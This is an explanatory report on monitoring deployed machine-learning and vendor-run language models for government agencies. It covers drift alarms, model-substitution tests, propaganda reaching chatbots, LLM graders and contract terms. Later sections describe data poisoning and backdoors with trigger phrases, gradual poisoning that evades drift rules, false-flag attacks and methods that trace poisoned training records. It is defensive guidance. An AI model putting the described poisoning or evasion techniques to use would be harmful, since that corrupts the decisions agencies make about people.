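4. Raise an alarm as soon as L is greater than U plus the tolerance.

If the average error rate never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance that this procedure ever raises an alarm is at most δ, however long it runs. The guarantee holds for data drift, label shift and concept drift, and with a suitable bound it also holds when conditions keep changing. Labels can arrive late and in batches, but this delays the alarm.

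Allowing for uncertainty about the normal error rate makes the alarm less sensitive. In one simulation with 1,000 baseline cases, this uncertainty added about 2.5 points to U. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm could go off only once the researchers were confident that the error rate was at least 7.5 points above the measured baseline.

The method distinguished harmful changes from harmless ones in tests on images. A network trained on clean handwritten digits was tested on digits that were blurred, shifted sideways or covered with a zigzag. Only the shifted digits consistently triggered the alarm, even though they look the least altered to a person. In a test on photographs with three levels of artificial fog, only the thickest fog was consistently harmful.

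An error rate averaged since deployment can be slow to reflect a recent failure. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases for 100 weeks and then in 30%. With the same number of labels each week, the average takes more than 33 weeks after the change to pass 15%, even before allowing for uncertainty.

Podkopaev and Ramdas describe getting round this by starting a new test every week and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This gives a weaker guarantee, which is that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ weeks, or only 20 weeks if δ is 5%. To raise that minimum to nearly ten years, the agency would have to set δ at 0.2% and accept slower detection. Small failures also take longer to detect than large ones. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay of its method is inversely related to the increase in the model's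 loss.

The guarantee covers only the kind of case that gets a label. If the benefits agency labels only flagged claims, the procedure tracks the error rate among those claims and does not detect a doubling of missed fraud.

### Correcting model-made labels with a few true ones

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, try to raise the alarm sooner without more true labels. A second model, the helper, guesses the labels of a large number of unlabelled cases. Estimates that use no true labels depend on assumptions about what has changed, but here a few true labels correct the helper's mistakes. For each batch, the estimated error rate is

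η × (helper's figure for unlabelled cases) + (true figure for labelled cases) − η × (helper's figure for labelled cases)

The helper's figure is the error rate the monitored model would have if the helper's labels were right. η sets how much the estimate relies on the helper.

Suppose that η is 1 and the helper's labels imply an error rate of 6% on 1,500 unlabelled claims. On 100 claims with true labels, the real error rate is 11%, but the helper's labels imply 7%. That is 4 percentage points too low, so the agency adds 4 points to the 6% and estimates an error rate of 10%. If the helper's errors follow a pattern, this estimate is more reliable than the 11% from the labelled claims alone, because it also uses the other 1,500 claims.

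The program sets η from earlier batches. It relies more on the helper when losses calculated from the helper's labels have closely followed the true losses. If η falls to zero, it uses only the true labels. It then calculates and compares bounds as Podkopaev and Ramdas do.

The guarantee on false alarms is also the same however bad the helper is, but a poor helper makes the alarm slower. The method needs at least one true label in every batch, and the labelled and unlabelled cases must come from the same population.

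Zhang and colleagues tested the new method with one true label and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. In the first test, they gradually added noise to photographs, and the classifier's average error rate passed the limit at step 600. Monitoring with true labels alone raised an alarm at about step 800, and the new method raised one at about step 760. A method that used no true labels did not raise an alarm during the test. In the second test, a language model began to receive questions that were too hard for it, and its error rate passed the limit at step 280. Monitoring with true labels alone raised an alarm at about step 530, and the new method raised one at about step 500.

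The new method shortened the delay by 20% in one test and 12% in the other, saving 30 to 40 true labels. This modest gain could matter to an agency where an investigator needs several days to determine each label. The gain was larger with better helpers. In the language-model test, the alarm came at about step 509 on average with the weakest helper and step 450 with the strongest.

The researchers set the total chance of a false alarm at 25%, which is high for an agency that would have to investigate every alarm. A lower limit would delay alarms. In their check on the language-model task, the false-alarm rate stayed below its target throughout.

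An agency can use this method only if the labels it treats as true are correct. If the accomplice supplies them, the program will adjust the helper towards his false answers. The agency should therefore draw claims at random and have somebody who hasn't seen the original decisions determine the true outcomes.

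## How can an agency monitor a language model that a vendor runs?

An agency can monitor a vendor's language model by repeatedly giving it the same tasks, comparing the results with a baseline, and having staff check a sample of real answers. These checks can detect a change cheaply, but they rarely show what changed and can't show what data the model learned from. The agency has to get that information from the vendor through its contract.

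### What the Pentagon can see on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is the US Department of Defense's internal platform for commercial language models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and on 31 August 2026 the department added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok. More than 1.7 million of the department's roughly 3 million personnel have used it, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*.

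Users choose a model, type a prompt and read the answer, but they can't see the training data or the weights. Answers also vary between runs because a language model usually picks each word partly at random, so a different answer to the same prompt doesn't prove that the vendor changed anything.

Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Mil is accredited at Impact Level 5, a cloud-security standard for sensitive unclassified information. A former official said the Defense Information Systems Agency and the National Security Agency take part in security testing before a model joins the platform. OpenAI says data from GenAI.mil stays inside the government environment and is not used to train its public or commercial models. These measures protect the department's data, but they don't test whether the model's answers are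 right. The published accounts don't make clear who keeps the logs or whether the department can obtain the probabilities behind each answer.

A change in one model could affect a lot of work, because users had built more than 100,000 custom agents on the platform by July 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). At the NIST workshops on monitoring, Rao and colleagues heard that agencies struggle to keep up with rapid vendor releases and to check new features before staff use them.

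### Choosing a fixed test set

A fixed test set is a set of inputs that the agency gives a model repeatedly to see whether its answers change. Public benchmarks are a poor substitute. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) points out that short-answer benchmarks cover few of the tasks, such as summarising and writing code, that people use language models for.

Suppose the benefits agency uses a vendor's model to summarise claimants' letters and answer staff questions about the rules. It could build the set as follows:

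1. Draw most of the cases at random from the past year's work, so that the results reflect ordinary use.
2. Add rare cases where a mistake would be costly, such as a letter that mentions a threat of eviction, and cases that the model has previously got wrong.
3. Have two members of staff write down what a correct answer must contain, such as the date of a move or the right payment.
4. Replace names and other personal details. Navy guidance forbids personally identifiable information on GenAI.mil, so real letters could not go into a test there.
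5. Record the exact prompt, attachments, model version and settings, including whether the model can search the web.

A change in settings can look like a change in the model. Grok for Government offers "auto", "fast" and "expert" modes. If "auto" adjusts the amount of reasoning for each question, as its name suggests, the same question asked twice could get different amounts.

The agency should keep the test set private, because a vendor that trained on it could raise the score without improving the service. It also has to update the correct answers when the law changes, or a model that still gives last year's payment rate would pass. Because the cases never change, the agency can't use them to detect that claimants have started sending different kinds of letters. For that, it needs drift tests on incoming letters and staff checks of recent answers.

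### Separating a change from random variation

If the agency runs each case several times, it can measure how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. Suppose that the set has 200 cases. The model always gets 150 of them right and 10 wrong, and it gets each of the other 40 right three times out of four, so its average accuracy is 90%. If pᵢ is the chance of a correct answer to case i, n is the number of cases and r is the number of runs per case, chance alone will usually keep the difference between two rounds of testing within

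1.96 × √(2 × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / r) / n

With one run per case, that is 3.8 percentage points, so a fall from 90% to 87% could easily be luck. With five runs it is 1.7 points, and the same fall probably reflects a real change.

An average score can also hide changes that cancel out, for example if the model gets better at dates and worse at payments. One test in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by comparing the old and new shares of correct answers for each question and averaging the absolute differences. To check whether chance could explain the result, the agency can pool the old and new answers to each question and split them at random, as it would when comparing batches of claims.

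Test runs should cover different days and times. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded its Claude models for weeks before anyone detected them, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to one model. A single test at a quiet hour could have missed them. An agency that tests every week also needs a method that accounts for repeated testing.

DailyBench, a public project, tested five language models four times a day, but its developer stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. An agency could easily afford that, but it would spend more on staff time to write the test cases and check the answers.

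### Is the interface still serving the same model?

Other tests check whether answers come from the same model as before, regardless of whether they are correct. Gao and colleagues called this model equality testing in 2024. They collected answers from a provider's interface and from a reference copy of the model, then compared the two collections using maximum mean discrepancy, which can also compare batches of claims. Their version of the measure counts the positions at which two answers contain the same token.

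With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected models that the researchers had compressed or given a hidden watermark at a median rate of 77.4%. It then flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than $1 each. Meta publishes Llama's weights, so the researchers could make their own reference copy. For a closed model such as ChatGPT, an agency could only compare new answers with ones it had saved earlier.

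Chauvin and colleagues found a cheaper signal. Before a language model picks a token, it calculates a probability for every possible token, and some interfaces return the logarithms of the highest ones. The method works like this:

1. Send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and save the log probabilities. Repeat this several times, because they fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed.
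2. Do the same later.
3. For each token, take the difference between its old and new average log probability. Ignore the signs and average these differences.
4. Use random splits, as before, to check whether chance could explain the result.

Only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a test that needs only the model's text output. The test uses "border inputs", where two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice. At the lowest temperature, the setting that makes a model's choices least random, a tiny change in the model can break the tie. The tester finds inputs that produce more than one answer, records those answers, and later checks whether one has disappeared.

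The researchers tested these methods on small artificial changes, such as brief extra training or deleted weights:

| Method | What the interface must return | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating 100 algebra questions | Text | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Text | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | Token probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | Text at the lowest temperature | 0.90 | $2.20 |

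The first three rows come from the 2025 study and the last from the 2026 study, which used more models and a wider range of changes. The costs are based on OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1. The uncertainty ranges for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the clearest advantage of tracking is its lower cost. Tracking was also much more sensitive to some very small changes, but an agency may not care about those.

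In live use, log-probability tracking found 37 suspected changes on 189 services over more than four months. No provider confirmed any of them. Two of the companies the researchers contacted didn't reply, and two others said they couldn't share details. The border-input test found lasting changes on 8 of 53 services in 23 days. One of these matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

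Neither method shows whether a change is harmful, since new hardware can also set off an alarm. An agency could run one of them every hour and, after an alarm, run its own test set to measure whether the model's work has gotten worse. The border-input test found usable inputs on 78% of the 131 services tested. It failed on two services that hid the model's reasoning, because the tester could not see the first token.

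### When only some requests go to another model

A provider might send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. This risk mainly affects agencies that buy through a reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a reseller that charged the official price for GPT-5 but returned answers that matched the profile of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tests a service by asking it for random numbers or strings. Each language model's answers depart from true randomness in a different way, so they can be used to identify the model. For pairs of models that the test could tell apart well, it detected a substitution 85% of the time on average when the substitute handled 30% of requests, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases. An alarm is weak evidence of fraud, however, because the test also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers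 that served the same model, which the researchers attribute to real differences in compression and software.

*API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test designed to ignore such honest differences. The test runs each returned answer through a copy of the advertised model and measures how improbable the answer is under that model. A provider's settings tend to shift these measurements together, so the test corrects for the overall shift, then counts the answers that are still very unusual. With 200 requests, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 services classed as honest. After the researchers adjusted model equality testing to tolerate the same honest differences, it detected none of the 10% substitutions in this comparison.

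The new test also failed completely in one setting an agency would care about, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model. The test requires the advertised model's weights, so an agency can't use it on ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok without the vendor's help.

### How Russian propaganda reaches chatbots

A model that searches the web can give new false answers even when the model itself has not changed. A well-known concern is the Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of websites that publishes pro-Russian stories in dozens of languages. PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein* reports an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. NewsGuard counted 3.6 million of the network's articles in 2024. It found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories in more than 33% of cases, and that seven of the chatbots cited its articles directly.

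Other audits found much lower rates. Journalists at the German broadcaster NDR asked chatbots 30 questions and found the network cited in only two cases, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. 24 Канал's *Заставляют врать о войне* describes an audit by Policy Genome, which asked six models about seven well-known Russian claims in three languages. The Western models were mostly accurate. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, made no outright errors in English or Ukrainian but supported the propaganda in two of its seven Russian answers (29%). The sample is small, but the result is a good reason to test a model in every language that staff use.

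The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, which researchers call data voids. About 70% of each model's answers on contested subjects repeated false or disputed claims from Kremlin-aligned sites. According to GDI, a chatbot searching for an obscure subject finds only the sites that cover it, and some of those exist to spread disinformation. Policy Genome's results fit this explanation, because its questions covered events such as the Bucha massacre, which have plenty of reliable coverage. But the two audits used different models and methods, so comparing them doesn't prove the explanation.

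The same false story can also enter a model through its training data. The remedies differ:

| | Learned in training | Found by live search |
|---|---|---|
| Who can fix it | The vendor | The vendor, or the agency if it controls the search settings |
| Remedy | Filter the data and train again, or correct the model with further training | Block the site, allow only approved sources, or turn off search |
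| Effect of deleting the web page | None until the vendor trains a new model | The answer can change as soon as the search index does |
| Evidence | The claim appears with search turned off | The claim appears only with search turned on, often with a link |

An agency can often tell the two apart by asking the same question several times with search on and several times with it off. The result isn't conclusive, since a model without search can also invent a claim or accept a false statement in the question.

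GDI suggests a regularly updated list of sites for models to exclude. This would help with known sites, but a propagandist can register new ones, and the list wouldn't fill the gap in reliable coverage. For official questions, an agency would do better to limit search to sources it has approved and have the model indicate when they contain no answer. ExecutiveGov links the Pravda network to GenAI.mil because GenAI.mil's models are trained on public web data, but gives no example of one repeating the network's claims. The department could check whether they do by adding questions about poorly covered subjects to its test set.

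### Using one model to grade another

Staff can't read thousands of answers every week, so an agency may use a second language model to grade them. In workshops that Rao and colleagues describe, participants asked how such graders should work alongside human ones, and the question is still open. An agency can begin by having staff grade a random sample without seeing the model's grades.

The overall rate of agreement can be misleading. Suppose that staff accept 180 of 200 answers and reject 20. The grader agrees on 176 of the good answers but rejects only 8 of the bad ones:

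- Overall agreement: (176 + 8) / 200 = 92%
- Bad answers caught: 8 / 20 = 40%

A grader that accepted everything would have agreed with staff 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Given how often each side accepts an answer, the two would agree 85.2% of the time by chance, so κ is about 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The agency should also measure how often two staff members agree, because frequent disagreement may mean the grading instructions are at fault.

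The grader can change too. Suppose it accepts 90% of January's answers and 84% of February's, and its vendor updated it in between. The agency runs January's saved answers through the new version, which accepts 85% of them. Five of the six points came from the grader, so the monitored model got worse by only about one point. Without the saved answers, the agency would have attributed the whole drop to the monitored model. It should also compare the new grades with the staff's original ones, since the new version may be rejecting more answers because it catches more real mistakes.

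An open model that the agency runs on its own machines is a safer grader, because the agency can keep the same file and check its hash. A grader from a different developer is also less likely to share the monitored model's mistakes. Staff still need to grade a random sample regularly, and the agency can use their grades to correct the grader's, just as a few true labels correct a helper model's guesses.

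### What to put in the contract

The agency can run some of these tests without permission, but most work better with the vendor's help. A contract should cover:

| Term | What it should require |
|---|---|
| Pinned versions | The vendor keeps a named version unchanged until an agreed date and returns its identifier with every answer. |
| Notice of changes | The vendor announces changes to the model, hidden instructions, safety filters, compression and search, not only new model names. |
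| Overlap | The old and new versions run side by side long enough for the agency to test both. |
| Logs | The agency can get prompts, answers, settings, search results and the agent's actions, with rules on privacy and how long to keep them. |
| Token probabilities | The interface returns them, at least for test requests. |
| Testing rights | The agency may run automated tests, and the vendor may not train on them or treat them differently from ordinary requests. |
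| Training data | The vendor describes its sources, cut-off date and filters, and gives the filters' detection and false-flag rates. |
| Incidents | The vendor reports faults that affected answers, including the dates and the share of requests. |

An agency that pins a model version also needs the right to test it. Chauvin and colleagues note that users have had no practical way to check whether a pinned version stays the same. The agency shouldn't keep an old version forever, though, because it would miss security fixes and improvements.

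Privacy can limit an agency's access to a vendor's logs. Rao and colleagues cite the concern that the logs may contain personal data, or that the vendor's promises to other customers may prevent it from sharing them. The agency should therefore ask for records of its own use and, where possible, keep them on its own systems.

Vendors may resist some of these terms, and an agency with only one supplier has little leverage. The Pentagon says that offering several models on GenAI.mil prevents dependence on a single vendor. But Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reports that plans to add Anthropic's Claude collapsed in a dispute over contractual limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Although that dispute was about how the military could use the model, not monitoring, an agency should settle its monitoring terms before staff depend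 on a model, and keep a test set ready in case it has to switch models.

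## Is it an attack or ordinary drift, and what should follow an alarm?

The speed of a change is weak evidence of its cause. Most sudden changes have innocent explanations, and a patient attacker can work slowly. An agency learns more by finding out which records changed, who changed them, and which training records led to a particular wrong answer. Until it knows the cause, it should limit its use of the model and put off retraining.

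### The gradual-versus-abrupt rule

In their May 2025 guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its US, UK and New Zealand partners give a simple rule for telling drift from an attack. Slow, gradual changes are more likely to be drift, and changes that are "abrupt and dramatic in one or more dimensions" are more likely to come from an attempt to compromise the model. They reason that drift ordinarily starts with small losses in performance, while attackers often want a large effect quickly.

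Some real attacks fit the rule. For example, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day. But people noticed that attack because it was abrupt, so cases like it are poor evidence about attacks that nobody noticed.

The rule does badly in four situations that a government agency could easily face:

- **A sudden natural change.** COVID-19 changed hospital X-rays enough to set off a drift test, and a lockdown could bring the benefits agency thousands of first-time claimants within weeks. The rule would point to an attack.
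- **An upstream change of units.** If an office switches from miles to kilometres, every distance it sends rises by 61% overnight. The guidance itself lists this change among the causes of drift, yet its rule would class it as a likely attack.
- **Gradual poisoning.** Suppose the accomplice falsifies about four labels a month, or 50 a year. Investigators close about 830 claims a month, and if they normally find fraud in 40% of them, the false labels lower the recorded rate to 39.5%. Chance alone often moves a monthly rate by 2 or 3 points. Each retraining adds the latest false labels, and the rule would suggest drift, if anyone noticed a change at all.
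- **A backdoor.** Average performance stays the same, so there is no change to classify as gradual or abrupt. Even when the gang uses its trigger phrase, the result is a few low scores among 200,000 claims.

Adding poisoned records a few at a time might work as well for an attacker as adding them all at once. The experiments with 250 poisoned documents suggest that the number of poisoned records matters more than their share of the training data.

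Whether a change looks abrupt also depends on how often the agency checks. If it tests the model once a year, twelve months of slow drift will appear as one large drop. Gradual tampering can look abrupt too, because labels that the accomplice falsified over a year all take effect when the retrained model goes live.

### How often is an abrupt alarm an attack?

Suppose that an agency gets 50 drift alarms a year and 20% of them are abrupt. It suffers one attack in ten years, and that attack has an 80% chance of causing an abrupt alarm and a 20% chance of causing a gradual one. These figures are invented, but over ten years they give:

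- Abrupt alarms: 50 × 10 × 20% = 100
- Abrupt alarms expected from the attack: 1 × 80% = 0.8
- Chance that an abrupt alarm is an attack: 0.8 / 100 = 0.8%
- Chance that a gradual alarm is an attack: 0.2 / 400 = 0.05%

The rule has some basis, since an abrupt alarm is 16 times as likely as a gradual one to be an attack. But an agency that assumed an abrupt alarm was an attack would still be wrong more than 99% of the time. The agency would have to suffer more than six such attacks a year for that assumption to be right more often than not.

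Nobody knows the true rate of attacks on government models. The calculation also depends on the attack setting off an alarm, which a backdoor may never do. A year without abrupt alarms is therefore poor evidence that nobody has poisoned the model.

More evidence can change the result a lot. Suppose investigators can trace 90% of attacks to a single outside source or staff account, but only 5% of innocent abrupt changes. Of the 100 abrupt alarms, about five innocent ones and 0.7 attacks would be traceable in this way, so the chance of an attack rises to about 13%. That is a good reason to read the edit log, though not enough to accuse anyone.

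### Evidence that separates the causes

| Cause | Records affected | Provenance records | Result of rechecking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the outside world | Usually many sources at once | No unusual edits or software changes | Old labels were right when investigators entered them |
| Fault in the data pipeline | Everything that passed through one program or office, often in one field | A new software version or failed queries at the time of the change | Scores improve once the agency corrects the field |
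| Poisoning | Records linked by a person, an employer, an account or a phrase | Edits from one account, or submissions from one source | Old labels are false, or the records share a feature that serves somebody's interest |

A change confined to one source is unlikely to be the result of a pandemic, but it could still come from a fault or a local event. If the new distances come from a single office and are all about 1.6 times the old ones, a switch from miles to kilometres explains them. If only the claims that name one employer have changed, and all in that employer's favour, somebody may have altered them deliberately.

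Provenance records show which account made a change and when. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise that whoever revises a dataset should digitally sign the new version, which makes it easier to trace who was responsible. A signature can still mislead investigators if an attacker has stolen the key.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its training records

Tracing starts with one wrong answer and looks for the training records that caused it. Suppose that a random check finds fraud in a claim that the model rated as low risk. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, describe a method that needs this wrong answer, the model, and all of its training data:

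1. Estimate how each training record affected the model, using the change in the model's final layer that would make it "forget" the record.
2. Sort the records into two groups with similar effects.
3. Make the model forget one group. The program fine-tunes it to give every possible answer the same probability for those records, while keeping its normal answers for the rest.
4. Check the wrong answer again. If the model is at least as confident in it as before, the forgotten group wasn't responsible, and the program sets that group aside.
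5. Divide the remaining records and repeat until no group can be set aside. The records left over are the suspects.

Step 4 compares the model's loss for the wrong answer, which is low when the model assigns that answer a high probability. In one test on small photographs, the average loss was 0.09. It fell to 0.02 when the model forgot a group of clean images and rose to 6.91 when it forgot the poisoned ones.

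Shan and colleagues traced 1,000 wrong answers in each of nine tests, five of which are in the table. Recall is the share of poisoned records that the method found.

| Model and attack | Training records | Precision | Recall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, with a yellow square as the trigger | 50,000 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 minutes |
| Faces, with a digital pattern as the trigger | 2.6 million | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 minutes |
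| Faces, with real eyeglasses as the trigger | 762 | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 minutes |
| Small photographs, clean-label attack on one image | 50,000 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 minutes |
| Malware detector, clean-label backdoor | 600,000 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 minutes |

The malware detector most resembles a claims model because its input is a list of 2,351 file properties rather than a picture. On the same attack, spectral signatures, which screen for outliers in a model's representations, reached a precision of only 2.1%. Tracing has an advantage because it starts from an attack that has already happened.

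Disguising the poisoned records didn't help the attacker much. When the researchers made the poisoned faces look more like clean ones to the tracing program, the attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 28%, and the program's precision was still about 96%.

The method can also help show whether poisoning caused a wrong answer. A poisoned answer stays the same when the model forgets clean records, but an ordinary mistake usually depends on so much of the training data that forgetting either group changes it. Shan and colleagues tested the method on 100 ordinary mistakes from each of five datasets, and on inputs that four evasion methods had altered to fool an unpoisoned model. It attributed none of these errors to poisoning. But the ordinary mistakes came from normal test data, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method separates poisoning from drift.

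### Would tracing work on the claims model?

The benefits agency should expect worse results. The three kinds of attack that used false labels each poisoned 10% of the training data, whereas the accomplice's 50 labels are less than 0.2% of the agency's 30,000. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) also found, in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, that the method does less well on unbalanced data, such as the agency's, where fraudulent cases are much rarer than honest ones. The method relies on gradients, so it doesn't directly suit models built from decision trees.

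In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested tracing with very few poisoned records, though on a different kind of model, a language model that completes code. They fine-tuned it, usually with 20 poisoned examples among 80,000 clean ones. Shan's method missed 17% to 89% of the poisoned examples, depending on the attack.

Their own method, CodeTracer, missed at most 3%. A second language model describes the unsafe behaviour in the bad code, a search program finds the 500 most similar training examples, and the second model judges whether each one behaves the same way. This costs about $0.33 per bad completion. After the researchers removed the examples CodeTracer identified, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time.

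Even so, most flags can be wrong when poisoned examples are rare. In one test, CodeTracer wrongly flagged only 40 of the 80,000 clean examples (0.05%), but there were just 20 poisoned examples to find, so about two-thirds of its flags were wrong. CodeTracer also relies on the bad code containing the behaviour to search for. A low fraud score is only a number, so an agency would have to search for features of the claim instead, such as the employer's name.

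Tracing has also worked on fine-tuned language models that write ordinary text. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured the model's internal state just before a bad answer and the change to that state that would make the answer more likely. They then ranked the training examples by how closely their measurements matched. They fine-tuned three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on about 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned with a trigger. Over 99% of the 250 examples their method ranked highest were poisoned. For six older methods, the share was 4% to 8%, about the same as choosing at random.

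Li and colleagues also traced false facts, such as a wrong chemical symbol for silver. Of the 100 examples ranked highest, between 88% and 98% were among the 100 that contained the planted errors. Tracing can therefore help correct a model, but a successful trace doesn't prove an attack, because an investigator's honest mistake can cause a wrong answer just as a deliberate false label can.

In federated learning, several agencies can train a shared model without showing one another their records. Jia and colleagues developed a method for tracing a wrong answer to the agency that contributed to it. The server saves copies of the model and of each agency's updates during training, then calculates how much each agency's updates pushed the model towards the wrong answer. An honest agency can also score high if it holds many records of the class the model wrongly chose. To distinguish it from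 an attacker, the method repeats the calculation with a random input, which the honest agency's updates also push towards that class.

Most agencies that buy a language model can't run these methods, because they have neither the weights nor the training data. They may still have the documents the model read before answering, and tools such as *AttnTrace* (2025) look there for the source of a malicious output. This could help with a prompt injection or a false web page, but not with poisoned training data.

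An attacker can also try to mislead an investigation by causing a wrong answer that traces back to innocent records. Shan and colleagues warn of these "false flag" attacks and advise agencies to have reliable provenance records and human confirmation before blaming anyone. If the trace leads to the sham employer's fifty claims, the benefits agency should have someone reopen the files before it confronts the accomplice.

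### The order of a response

When an alarm goes off, the agency often doesn't know whether it has an attack or a malfunction, so its first steps should be the same for both:

1. Preserve the evidence, and suspend any scheduled retraining or deletion of data.
2. Limit what the model can decide.
3. Return to an earlier verified version, if there is one that suits current conditions.
4. Label a fresh sample of cases.
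5. Find the cause.
6. Retrain only if the cause calls for it.

An agency with 50 alarms a year can't go through all six steps every time. It could save the evidence automatically after every alarm and continue only if the model's scores have shifted, its estimated accuracy has fallen, or the change comes from a single source.

The evidence should include the model file, the training data, recent inputs and scores, the baseline, the edit logs and the version of every program in the pipeline. If a vendor supplies the model, the agency has to ask for some of this immediately. ExecutiveGov reports that model providers, resellers and cloud companies may control the technical records, and that participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop wanted contracts to include commitments on evidence.

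An agency can limit a model without switching it off. The benefits agency could keep using the scores to choose claims for investigation, but stop paying claims without review just because they have low scores. AI agents need stronger limits because they can reach many connected services. Workshop participants noted that isolating one computer may not stop a compromised agent, and recommended revoking its credentials and limiting its permissions.

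### When an earlier version is no safer

A matching hash proves that an old model file is the one the agency stored, but not that its training data were sound. If the accomplice began two years ago, last year's model was trained on about 50 of his false labels. An older version might be free of them but too out of date to detect current kinds of fraud.

Going back to an older model can also fail to fix the problem. If an upstream office has switched to kilometres, the old model will misread the distances too. After a sudden change such as a pandemic, the old model may do even worse than the current one, which has learned from more recent cases.

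The agency should therefore run both versions on the same recent claims before it switches. If claims that name one employer score high with the old version and low with the new one, investigators should look more closely at the labels added between the two versions. If no earlier version is suitable, investigators can choose claims at random and by simple rules that the agency agreed in advance.

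### Fresh labels first, retraining last

The agency needs a random sample of recent claims to measure how well the model now works, and a separate sample from any suspicious source. The second sample can be small. If 2% of ordinary low-scoring claims are fraudulent, 50 checks will find about one case, compared with about 25 if half of the sham employer's claims are fraudulent and the agency checks 50 of those. Staff who had no part in the original decisions should check both samples.

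ExecutiveGov reports that Senator Edward Markey has introduced a bill to create a five-member federal board that would investigate major AI and cybersecurity incidents. Even if the bill passes, agencies will have to find the cause of most alarms themselves.

Some systems retrain automatically after a drift alarm, which skips this investigation. The newest records are the most likely to contain whatever set off the alarm, so if they are poisoned, retraining teaches the model to follow them. If the program then adopts the new training file as its baseline, the alarm stops because the test treats the poisoned records as normal, and the agency may conclude that retraining has fixed the problem.

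Poisoning can also prevent its own correction. Once the model gives the gang's claims low scores, investigators stop opening them. The next training file then has no new labels for the sham employer that could contradict the false ones.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend retraining as a remedy for drift. But elsewhere in the same guidance, they advise cleaning the data before every training run and retesting the model each time new data or user feedback goes in.

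The agency's next step depends on the cause. If a pipeline fault is to blame, the agency should repair it and rescore the affected claims, usually without retraining. If the world has changed, it should retrain the model on recent cases with reliable labels. If somebody has poisoned the data, it should correct the false labels, check everything else the same person or source supplied, and retrain from scratch. Before the new model goes live, the agency should test it on the cases whose wrong answers started the investigation and on freshly labeled cases kept out of training. It also needs to review the decisions it made while the model was wrong, since some claimants may have waited for money they were owed.

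## What must agencies monitor, and what have auditors found?

US federal agencies must monitor the AI they use for important decisions, including any changes in its data, but the rule sets no test, frequency or minimum accuracy. The European Union has set more detailed duties, including one on data poisoning, but has postponed them until at least December 2027. Most other official documents are advice. Auditors have found agencies that couldn't document where a model's training data came from, or didn't know whether a system in daily use was working as expected.

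### The US duty to monitor high-impact AI

The main federal rule is Memorandum M-25-21, which OMB, the White House budget office, issued in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A use can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. OMB presumes that certain uses qualify, including detecting fraud in government services. A US agency with the claims model would therefore have to follow the practices or explain in writing to its chief AI officer why the model didn't meet the definition.

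Three of the practices concern data and accuracy:

- **Testing before deployment.** An agency must test the AI in a way that reflects real-world outcomes. If it can't see the vendor's code, model or data, it must query the service and observe the answers, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results.
- **An impact assessment.** It must summarise the data used to develop, train, test and operate the AI, and explain why they suit the purpose. Someone in the agency who had no part in the development must review the assessment.
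- **Monitoring after deployment.** An agency must test the AI and have people review it periodically, "where feasible". The monitoring must be designed to detect changes to the AI and "changes to the context of use or associated data".

The last duty clearly covers data drift, and a change in how fraudsters behave is arguably a change in context. But OMB leaves the method to the agency, and the duty does not require random checks of low-scoring claims. The benefits agency could therefore test its input fields monthly, report that it monitors for changes in the data, and still miss concept drift.

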